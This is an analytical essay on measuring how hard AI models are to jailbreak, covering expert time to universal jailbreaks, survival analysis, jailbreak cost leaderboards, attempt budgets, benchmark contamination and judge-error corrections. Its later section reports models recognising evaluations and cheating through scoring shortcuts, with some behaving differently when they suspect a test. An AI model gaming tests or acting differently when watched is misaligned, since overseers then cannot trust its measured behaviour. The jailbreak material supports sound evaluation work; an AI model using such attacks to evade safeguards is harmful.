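Evaluators can still measure how much work it takes to break a model that refuses almost everything on a fixed test. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed a 1.4% chance that a single attack on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would get help with chemical weapons. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average. Against a successor with a rate of 0.35%, the attacker would need about 286, or four times as much work.

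*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that developers should aim to make attacks too resource-intensive for realistic attackers, since perfect robustness is unattainable. It counts the computing operations each attack uses, which puts very different attacks on one scale. The number of operations needed to break a model varied up to about fivefold between categories of harmful request. Other evaluators count dollars or hours of expert time.

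### The 10-minute and 7-hour systems

The best-known comparison of this kind is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. It timed how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of harmful requests. The first system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack worked. The second took more than 7 hours, and the expert had to invent a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well.

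The UK AI Security Institute described this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models. It did not name the models or say that the same company made both. It also wrote that progress had been much more limited for some systems, for requests outside biology and for open-weight models, and that the report "should not be read as a forecast". A shorter post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, gives the 40-fold figure with the warning that "This progress is not universal."

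The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, was less careful. It reported that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours "between model generations", "a roughly 40-fold improvement". It noted that protection varies between companies and that the findings are not a prediction. But it left out that the figure came from two systems and one category of request, so readers could easily conclude that AI models in general had become 40 times harder to break. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) repeated the 40-fold figure. Computer Weekly reported an increase "across multiple model generations", which a comparison of two systems can't show.

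### How uncertain the 40-fold figure is

If an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of searching, the time to a jailbreak follows an exponential distribution, so search times vary widely. If the average is 3 hours, about one search in twenty succeeds within 10 minutes and about one in ten takes more than 7 hours.

For two systems, dividing each measured time by that system's true average gives two results whose ratio follows an F distribution with 2 and 2 degrees of freedom. The probability of a value below x in this distribution is x/(1 + x), so 95% of values lie between 1/39 and 39. Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes, so the 95% interval for the ratio of the true averages runs from 42/39 to 42 × 39, or about 1 to 1,600.

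On this assumption, the two times barely rule out equal robustness and are also compatible with a difference of several hundredfold. More tests or a more predictable search would narrow the interval. The table illustrates both effects for an observed ratio of 42.

| Assumption | 95% interval for the true ratio |
|---|---|
| One exponential time per system | 1.1 to 1,600 |
| One time per system, made up of four equal exponential stages | 9.5 to 190 |
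| Average of five exponential times per system | 11 to 160 |

The five times in the last row would have to come from experts who did not share their findings, because anyone who already knew a working attack would need only minutes.

The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the pair because of its result. The institute has tested more than 30 systems and does not explain why it highlighted these two. If it had timed jailbreaks of five equally robust systems and compared the shortest time with the longest, it would have seen a gap of 42-fold or more about 22% of the time, because selecting extremes exaggerates differences, as it does with record scores.

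But the testers had more evidence than the two numbers. A public attack broke the first system and would presumably have worked again in a repeat test, so the 10-minute result was probably not luck. The second system needed a new attack. Several companies had also added safeguards in the meantime, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations for harmful content. This evidence makes a real difference between the systems much more likely than the first row of the table suggests, although it doesn't show whether the difference is closer to 10-fold or 100-fold.

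### Why the time can change when the safeguards don't

The time to a jailbreak depends partly on which attacks the tester already knows. Once the expert had found the new attack on the second system, a colleague told about it could probably have repeated it in minutes against the same safeguards. A developer that blocked the one public attack on the first system might have raised the time to jailbreak it from minutes to hours without making other attacks any harder. The 42-fold ratio is therefore partly a comparison between the time to apply a known attack and the time to invent a new one.

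Testers also get better. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, called time "a pretty rough metric" and said that whenever defenders made progress, the team responded with more sophisticated attacks. If the testers had become twice as fast between the two tests, they would have needed 14 hours for the second system with their earlier skills. The increase would then have been 84-fold, so the measured increase would understate the progress. Replacing an experienced tester with a beginner can make a system seem to have improved when it hasn't.

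The choice of systems and requests can affect the time to a jailbreak as much as the release date does. Davies gave the example of a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a 30-fold gap. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. An evaluator who timed an old system on biology and a new one on other requests could get 10 minutes both times and see no progress.

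A newer figure from the institute is hard to compare with its earlier ones. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Davies's team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The earlier seven-hour figure came from a biology test, so the slightly shorter time isn't evidence that safeguards have got worse. It may even be a sign of progress, because Davies had earlier said that getting answers to requests outside biology took about 10 minutes, but only if both figures are based on the same standard of success and a similar choice of model.

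### When a test ends without a jailbreak

If a tester gives up after 20 hours, the result shows only that a jailbreak would take more than 20 hours. Statisticians call such a result censored. *Deep Survival Analysis* (2016) defines a censored observation as one where the failure time is known only to exceed a certain value.

A censored result, in which testing ends without a jailbreak, is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. If the chance of success is constant over time, the rule of three puts the 95% lower limit on the average time to a jailbreak at about a third of the time spent. Twenty hours without a jailbreak therefore shows only that the average is at least 6.7 hours, less than the expert took to break the institute's second system.

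Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, combines complete and censored times. Suppose five experts separately attack one system. Three find a jailbreak, after 2, 5 and 9 hours, and two stop without finding one, after 4 and 10 hours.

| Treatment of the two unfinished tests | Estimated average time |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5.3 hours |
| Count them as jailbreaks at the time they stopped | 6 hours |
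| Count their hours but no jailbreak | 10 hours |

The last row divides all 30 hours of searching by the three jailbreaks, which is the standard estimate if the chance of success is constant. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) advises against leaving censored cases out, because they may have features that make the event less likely. In jailbreak testing, the censored cases will often be the most robust systems, so dropping them removes the best evidence of progress.

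The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of tests that would still be without a jailbreak at each point in time, without assuming a constant chance of success. In the example, one of five tests succeeds at 2 hours, leaving 80%. The expert who stops at 4 hours then drops out of the count. One of the remaining three tests succeeds at 5 hours, which leaves 80% × 2/3, or 53%, and one of the last two succeeds at 9 hours, which leaves 27%. Counting the two tests that ended without a jailbreak would give 40%, because it treats the test that stopped at 4 hours as if it had run the full 10 hours without a jailbreak.

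Both estimates assume that experts stop for reasons unrelated to how hard the system is to jailbreak. If they give up early on systems that seem unbreakable, survival analysis will make those systems look weaker than they are.

Changes in the time allowed can also create a false trend. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers now get days instead of weeks before a release. Suppose every system takes 40 hours to break on average, with the same chance of success in each hour. Experts would break 86% of systems in 80 hours, but only 33% in 16 hours. A chart of the share of systems broken would show a large improvement that came entirely from shorter tests. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing how long each test lasted, including the unsuccessful ones.

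### Counting attempts instead of hours

Automated attacks make it easy to collect many such times. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. Their attacking system tried up to ten strategies per prompt, with up to ten conversational turns each, and stopped at the first success. They counted strategies, rather than hours, until the first jailbreak.

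They plotted the share of prompts broken so far after each of ten strategies, and they call the sum of the ten values Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. Suppose two agents each end with an ASR of 60%. If all the jailbreaks against one agent come on the first strategy, its total is 10 × 0.6 = 6. If those against the other come evenly over the ten strategies, its total is 3.3. By ASR alone, the two agents would be equally robust. Totals are comparable only if the maximum number of strategies is the same, since raising it from 10 to 20 would raise the total for an unchanged agent.

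Talokar and colleagues also used a Cox model, which estimates how a feature such as the language of the attack changes the chance that the next strategy succeeds, given that the earlier ones failed. They allowed each harmful task its own underlying difficulty, so a mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't bias the comparison. The basic model assumes that the feature multiplies the chance by the same factor throughout the test. That would be wrong for a safeguard that blocks every known attack but no new ones, because its effect would disappear once the attacker started inventing attacks. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) compared Cox models of language model robustness with accelerated failure time models, in which a feature multiplies the time to failure. A claim that a jailbreak takes 40 times longer fits the second kind of model better.

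Averaging over many prompts can also distort forecasts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) drew 10,000 random variations of each prompt and found that the share of prompts still unbroken did not fall at a constant rate. The easy prompts break first, so the ones that remain are harder. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half the prompts and a 0.1% chance on the other half. After 10 attempts, 67% of prompts remain unbroken. Assuming a constant rate, a forecaster would predict that 2% remain after 100 attempts, but the true share is 45%.

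### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

The *AI Security Leaderboard*, which Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI published in July 2026, estimates the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 by an experienced red-teamer, and tested them in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

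Testing every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the team tested them in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak.

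| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between random and expert-chosen attacks is also large. For Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's, so the hours and dollars needed for a jailbreak depend heavily on who is attacking.

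The dollar figures are much less certain than the ranking. The $58 is what the team spent on testing the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find just one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

This version adjusts for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. It assumes that the attacker screens each candidate on a few requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100 and stops at the first that passes. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the estimate is $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the screening. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for the same model and domain, apparently using the simple average. The highest of these three prices is about 40 times the lowest, as large a gap as between the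 institute's two systems, although all three are for the same safeguards. Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their formula and always got the same order of models, so the ranking is fairly reliable. But a forecaster can compare prices from two editions of the leaderboard only if FAR.AI calculates them in the same way.

Prices also change for reasons unrelated to safety. The estimates use what developers charge for access to their models, so a developer that halved its charges would halve the apparent cost of a jailbreak. The estimates also leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit and the pay of anyone using it, so Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without the toolkit, the figures show relative difficulty and not an actual price.

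The figure for the two models that withstood testing is a lower limit based on the rule of three. Timm and colleagues write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. This claim is too strong, because their formula estimates average spending. If the average were $14,200 and every candidate had the same chance of working, about one attacker in ten would succeed for less than $1,500. The limit also grows with the size of the test. If the team had tried ten times as many attacks without success, the limit would have been about $142,000 for the same models.

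Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, so both have the same $14,200 limit in that domain. The judge's high miss rate in biology weakens those limits as evidence of strong safeguards. If the judge missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score only 67%, too low to count as universal. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, since some biology attacks passed the threshold on Grok 4.3.

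The leaderboard also can't show whether the most robust models are improving. Testers found no universal jailbreaks in two of the models or in their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the results give only a lower limit on the time and money needed to find one in either generation. Testers would need stronger attacks to tell the generations apart. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models but cost much more to run. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models come out, but it does not seem to have published a second edition as of early December 2026.

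## When the test, or the model's response to it, changes over time

A forecaster who compares two editions of a leaderboard, or two papers published a year apart, assumes that both measured the same thing. If they didn't,

observed trend = true trend + trend in the systematic error

Measurement error affects the trend only if it drifts over time. This drift can come from a judge that misreads the style of newer models, or from changes in the number of attempts, the age of the attacks, or how well models recognise a test.

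### Why more data makes a false trend look certain

Suppose two successive models both have a true ASR of 20%. The test overstates the older model's ASR by 2.5 points and understates the newer model's by 2.5 points, so the average measured ASR falls from 22.5% to 17.5%. The table shows how this false five-point drop would look in tests of different sizes.

| Requests per model | Standard error of the fall | Typical 95% interval for the fall | Chance that the fall is significant |
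|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.0 points | −2.8 to 12.8 points | 24% |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 1.5 to 8.5 points | 80% |
| 5,000 | 0.8 points | 3.4 to 6.6 points | nearly 100% |

With 200 requests, the tester would usually attribute the fall to chance. With 5,000, almost every repetition would show a statistically significant improvement, and the confidence interval would exclude the true change of zero, because the standard error does not include systematic error. If the drift continues, adding more models to a chart causes a similar problem by narrowing the interval around the wrong slope.

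The size of a trend is therefore a better guide than its statistical significance. Five points of drift could explain all of a five-point fall but only an eighth of a 40-point fall.

### How the number of attempts changes the estimand

If a model answers a harmful request on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it answers at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392. These figures all describe the same model correctly, but they estimate different quantities, so a trend makes sense only if every point uses the same number of attempts.

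The next table illustrates a model whose chance of success per attempt halves with each generation, while testers double the budget.

| Generation | Chance per attempt | ASR with 10 attempts | Budget in use | ASR with that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 34% | 10 | 34% |
| 2 | 2% | 18% | 20 | 33% |
| 3 | 1% | 10% | 40 | 33% |

A forecaster who overlooked the larger budgets would conclude that robustness had not changed. If testers cut their budgets to save money, the same oversight would make robustness seem to improve when it had not.

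Even when attempt budgets are fixed, ASR can fall at one budget and rise at another. Suppose an old model always answers 20% of requests and never answers the rest, so its ASR is 20% whatever the budget. If its successor has a 5% chance of answering any request on each attempt, ASR falls to 5% against an attacker who tries once but rises to 92% against one who tries 50 times.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they re-examined the comparison described earlier between an attack scored on the best of 392 responses (89%) and a rival scored on one (31%). The rival had generated 500 candidate prompts for each request, and they suggest it would have been fairer to score it on the best result from 392 of those.

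They then used two Llama 2 models to draw 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the first attack's 49 combinations of temperature and related settings. The share of single responses that succeeded stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. A higher temperature made success less likely on many requests, but it raised the chance on others from practically zero to a small one, which can be enough for an attacker with 49 attempts.

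In a separate test, they sent each of 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, at a very high temperature and without any jailbreak technique. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 attempts succeeded. An earlier study had reported a 31% success rate for the same model and requests, using one response per request. Plotting the two figures as successive measurements would show a large drop in robustness, even though the model had not changed.

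The earlier study also reported 88% for its best jailbreak method, counting the best of about 50 attempts, and most of the other methods scored below 60% on Llama 2. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but simple repetition did about as well as some elaborate attacks. The 83% probably overstates unsafe behaviour, since many of those 160 requests are harmless and the judge had 50 chances per request to make a false positive.

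Readers often can't tell which estimand a paper used. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define the ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Papers also use the same label differently. "Top-1" ASR is the share of requests that at least one attack breaks in one paper, and the ASR of the single best attack across all requests in another. If three attacks each work on a different third of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 33%.

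A change in the mix of topics can have a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers rarely match the difficulty of requests across categories, so a benchmark might contain easy questions about adult content and hard ones about hate speech. A new edition with more of the hard questions would produce lower ASRs for the same models.

### How attacks age

Testers can avoid these problems by keeping the requests, attacks and budget the same, but a fixed test also goes out of date. Once an attack is public, developers can train their models to resist it. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer that includes a benchmark's contents in a new model's training data. The old and new models' scores on that benchmark are then no longer comparable. A fair comparison also doesn't always need an identical procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a tester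 measuring toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and French.

Stronger attacks can keep a jailbreak test relevant, but they make the trend harder to read. These illustrative ASRs show why.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Old attack | 60% | 20% |
| New attack | 90% | 60% |

Suppose an old attack succeeds 60% of the time on an older model and 20% of the time on a newer one. A stronger attack, developed between the two releases, succeeds 60% of the time on the newer model and more often on the older one. A tester who always used the strongest attack available would report 60% for each model at its release and miss the newer model's progress. If the new attack instead succeeded 90% of the time on both models, a tester who kept using the old attack would report a fall of 40 points, even though the new attack worked equally well on both. Testers can tell these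 cases apart by running the new attack on the older model, which then serves as an anchor model.

Attackers can also adapt to a particular defence. Adaptive tests generally find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks misses, so a determined attacker could succeed more often than the attacks on the list do.

The choice of attacks can greatly affect how well a defence scores, even when the attacks aren't adapted to it. *SoK*, the survey of jailbreak research, reports results on two small models for Hidden State Guard, a defence that looks for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity. It eliminated at least 96% of successes for 11 of 13 attacks, but only 20% to 49% for the other two, one that spreads a request over a conversation and one that uses other languages. A benchmark built from only the 11 attacks would make the defence look almost perfect.

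### Did newer models make a "qualitative leap"?

The survey's claim of a "qualitative leap" in robustness rests on those 13 attacks, which date from 2023 to 2025, and on 200 HarmBench requests. Among the ten models it covers, the average ASR was 61% for the two released in 2023, 44% for the four from 2024 and 36% for the four from 2025.

Models differed more within a year than between years. Among the 2025 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 23% and Qwen3-235B averaged 62%, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B from 2023. A straight line through the ten averages falls by 12 points a year, but its 95% interval runs from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 5.

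The most robust model, OpenAI's o1-mini at 17%, came out in 2024, although the survey attributes the large improvement to "post-2025 models". The survey's text gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average of about 17%, but its scores in the survey's table average 23%.

The models differ in more than release date. Mistral 7B and the 2024 Llama and Qwen2.5-7B models are small and freely downloadable, while the three most robust are closed products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Within the Qwen family, robustness did not improve steadily. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57%, the later Qwen2.5-Max 35%, and Qwen3-235B 62%.

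The apparent progress also depends heavily on the attack. The table compares GPT-3.5 Turbo with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on five of the 13.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 92.5% | 1.0% | −91.5 points |
| LLM-Adaptive | 95.0% | 5.0% | −90.0 points |
| ActorBreaker | 70.0% | 35.5% | −34.5 points |
| ReNeLLM | 83.0% | 79.5% | −3.5 points |
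| CipherChat | 9.5% | 42.5% | +33.0 points |
| Average of all 13 | 59.2% | 23.2% | −36.0 points |

Jailbreaking would look nearly solved in a paper that used only GPTFuzzer, while ReNeLLM alone would show almost no progress. CipherChat disguises requests in cipher, which less capable models may fail to follow, so the rise in its ASR may partly reflect better comprehension. The survey ran each attack with the settings from its original paper, which probably suited the models of the time and so would make newer models look more robust.

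The results are good evidence that some developers' models became much more robust to many known attacks, but they don't show a large, general improvement from one generation of models to the next.

### How much training on the test could explain

HarmBench came out in early 2024, so developers could have trained later models on it. *SoK* reports two checks on whether this explains the improvement.

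For the first check, the researchers wrote new requests that overlap little with HarmBench. They report that newer models beat older ones by 40.2 points on HarmBench and 36.0 on the new requests, which suggests that most of the improvement is general. But those figures match a comparison of two older models with the two most robust newer ones. Across all nine models with results on both sets, newer models beat older ones by an average of about 15 points on HarmBench and only 6 on the new requests.

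Some perfect scores on HarmBench also disappeared on the new requests. Qwen2.5-Max's ASR rose from 0% to 74% against LLM-Adaptive and from 0% to 66% against ReNeLLM. Chance can't explain jumps of that size. The developer may have trained the model on HarmBench, or something may have gone wrong in the runs that produced the zeros.

The six-point gap is uncertain. Two of the survey's tables give results for Qwen2.5-7B on the new requests, but the average is 52% in one and 62% in the other. Two of the four "older" models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-7B, came out after HarmBench, so the older group may include models whose training data contained it.

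The second check was to train two older models on HarmBench deliberately. Their average attack success rate on the benchmark fell from 60% to 32%, compared with 20% for the two most robust newer models. Training on the test therefore closed about 70% of the gap, which is too much for a forecaster to dismiss as minor, although the survey emphasises the 12 points that remain. The experiment doesn't show that any developer actually trained on the benchmark.

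The benefit also varied by attack. GPTFuzzer's ASR fell from 87.5% to 6% on one of the models and from 74.5% to 0% on the other. ReNeLLM's fell only from 82% to 62% and from 85% to 70%.

According to the survey, the trained models also improved by 26.1 points on the new requests, which would mean they had learned more than HarmBench's list. That figure may be wrong, because all 13 results for the trained Qwen model on the new requests are identical to those for the trained Mistral model on HarmBench, which looks like a copying error. The new requests also came with the same 13 attacks, so neither check tested the models against an unfamiliar attack.

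### When a model recognises a test

Even if testers could keep a test fresh, its measurement error could still change over time because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score doesn't accurately measure how it behaves in real use.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can change quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model whose awareness rose from 2% of cases early in a training run to 20.6% late in the run. It also reports that some alignment training, meant to improve a model's behaviour, at least doubled awareness in OpenAI's o3. Developers could therefore change both a model's safety and the error in measuring it at the same time.

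In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared AI agents' success rates in safety evaluations with their success rates on comparable decisions in real use. The agents were working on long tasks and had to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluations, the reverse of the obvious worry that models behave better during tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

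The comparison can't fully rule out that the evaluations were harder than the production decisions. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment, which is stronger evidence that the models' beliefs mattered. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

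Evaluation scores could show a false trend if newer models are better at guessing the objective. Suppose models succeed 95% of the time when they guess correctly and 65% when they don't. If the share of correct guesses rises from 50% to 80%, the evaluation score rises from 80% to 89%, even if behaviour in real use stays the same.

Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts an agent to cheat by taking a shortcut. It compared the original prompt with one that began by saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

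| Model | Cheating rate, original prompt | Cheating rate, told of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The improvement from one release to the next is 23 points with the original prompt and 46 points with the added sentence, so the choice of prompt can double a forecaster's estimate of the rate of progress.

The experiment covered one environment and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They fit another observation in the post. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a wider set of tests designed to tempt it, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it also cheated when peralice gave it an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws in its scoring. Its low cheating rate on the designed tests may be partly due to recognising them as tests.

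Anthropic has measured how often awareness of being tested affects its models' choices. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), by another LessWrong contributor, reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level, up from 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed behaviour.

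A forecaster can't correct for rising test awareness without knowing whether it raises or lowers measured misbehaviour. Suppose every model would misbehave in 10% of transcripts if it never suspected a test. A rise in awareness from 32% to 43% of transcripts would by itself lower the measured rate from 6.8% to 5.7% if awareness prevented all misbehaviour, or raise it from 13.2% to 14.3% if awareness doubled misbehaviour.

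More realistic tests can reduce the problem. OpenAI notes that it already draws many of its evaluations from real traffic, which makes them harder to recognise. Its paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models judged simulated use to be a test about as often as they judged real use to be one. In 8 of the 11 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did. A simulation of ordinary use may still provide little evidence about robustness to determined attackers, who make up a small part of real traffic.

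These studies of awareness concern how agents behave, and none measured a jailbreak ASR. A model that recognises a jailbreak benchmark might refuse more often, which would lower its ASR, or it might comply because it has concluded that nobody will act on the answer, which would raise it. Testers could look for these effects by sending the same jailbreaks to successive models with and without a statement that the prompts are part of a test. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the statement should also name the test's objective, since only mentioning an evaluation had no significant effect on their agents.

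## How to correct scores and trends for measurement error

A forecaster can correct some of these errors after the fact, such as a judge's false positives, but can only estimate bounds for others, such as the effect of test awareness. A full correction takes six steps. Judge error comes first because it affects every score, and the trend comes last because its uncertainty includes any uncertainty left from the earlier steps. The worked figures are illustrative, and most use the same imaginary judge as before (TPR 0.85, FPR 0.10) and the same four model generations, which scored 40%, 25%, 17.5% and 13.75%.

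### Step 1: Correct each score for judge error

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Applied to a jailbreak benchmark, it is

corrected ASR = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the fourth generation, this gives (13.75 − 10) / 0.75, or 5%, which is the true ASR. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when the TPR equals the FPR, because the denominator is zero. A judge with equal rates flags jailbreaks and harmless responses equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the ASR. If the two rates are close but not equal, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies every other error.

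Testers have to estimate both rates from a calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the standard error of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁) / (TPR − FPR)

Here p is the observed ASR, θ the corrected ASR and n the number of test responses. The calibration set contains m₀ harmless responses and m₁ jailbreaks. With 400 test responses and 100 labelled examples of each kind, the standard error for the fourth generation is about 4.4 points. Uncertainty about the FPR accounts for 73% of the variance, and uncertainty about the TPR for less than 1%. Labelling 1,000 harmless responses instead of 100 would cut the standard error to about 2.6 points, while increasing the test responses to 4,000 would cut it only to 3.9.

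The corrected score is just as sensitive to a wrong FPR. The true ASR would be 7.5% if the FPR were 0.08 and 2.4% if it were 0.12. Changing the TPR to 0.75 or 0.95 would move the corrected ASR only to 5.8% or 4.4%.

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate would run from −3.7% to 13.7%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use a version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count and cuts the interval off at zero, which gives a range of 0% to about 13%.

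Some testers only need to know whether the ASR is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the judge's score a model must stay below to pass, allowing for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose the limit is a true ASR of 10%, and the tester accepts a 5% chance of passing a model exactly at the limit. With the calibration set above and 400 test responses, the threshold is 12.0%, so the fourth generation fails with a score of 13.75%. With 10,000 test responses, the threshold rises only to 13.0%, and the model still fails. With 400 test responses and 1,000 labelled harmless responses in the calibration set, the threshold is 14.0% and the model passes.

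### Which responses to label

The calibration set should include labeled responses from each attack and each model in the test. Nguyen and colleagues show that a judge with different error rates on two attacks can rank them in the wrong order. For example, an attack with a true ASR of 20% has a measured ASR of 15.6% if the judge has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.02 on its responses. A weaker attack, with a true ASR of 15%, has a measured ASR of 22% if the rates are 0.90 and 0.10.

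If a request counts as broken when any of several responses succeeds, the labels should cover whole requests. The chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of attempts, so the correction needs the false positive rate per request.

Robust models produce few jailbreaks, so a random sample of 200 responses from the fourth generation would contain only about ten. Testers may be tempted to label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses instead. About 31 of the flagged responses and one of the unflagged would be jailbreaks, so a simple count would give a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 41%.

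Weighting each labelled response by the number of responses it represents corrects this. If the full run has 550 flagged and 3,450 unflagged responses, each labelled flagged response represents 5.5 responses and each labelled unflagged one represents 34.5. The weighted counts give a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 10%, close to the real rates.

Lee and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two kinds of response. For the fourth generation, the rule is to label about five harmless responses per jailbreak. With 200 labels, that lowers the standard error from 4.4 points to 3.8.

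Using several judges does not replace human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that the average of several judges' scores did not correlate clearly with human ratings, and that on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests that judges scored most accurately raised their average accuracy to 70%, but dropping the other requests also changes the quantity being estimated.

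### Step 2: Compare the correction with other estimators

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips the error rates. It takes a random sample of responses that both people and the judge have scored, measures how far the judge's ASR is from the human one, and subtracts the difference from the judge's ASR on the full test:

PPI estimate = judge's ASR on the test − (judge's ASR on the sample − human ASR on the sample)

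In a typical sample from the fourth generation, the judge would report 13.75% and people 5%. Subtracting the difference of 8.75 points gives 5%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They also analyse PPI++, which starts from the human ASR and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts:

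PPI++ estimate = human ASR on the sample + λ × (judge's ASR on the test − judge's ASR on the sample)

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the best weight is only 0.2.

The table compares the standard errors for the fourth generation when each method uses 200 human labels. The first five rows are based on formulas from Lee, Chen and their colleagues.

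| Method | Responses that people label | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 100 jailbreaks, 100 harmless | 4.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | Random sample | 3.7 points |
| PPI | Random sample | 2.8 points |
| Human labels alone | Random sample | 1.5 points |
| PPI++ | Random sample | 1.4 points |
| Human labels, with the judge choosing whom to check | All 55 flagged, 145 of 345 unflagged | 1.2 points |

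For a model this robust, human labels alone give a more precise estimate than either the Rogan–Gladen correction or ordinary PPI. Nearly 70% of the judge's flags are false, so its verdicts add little information to the human labels.

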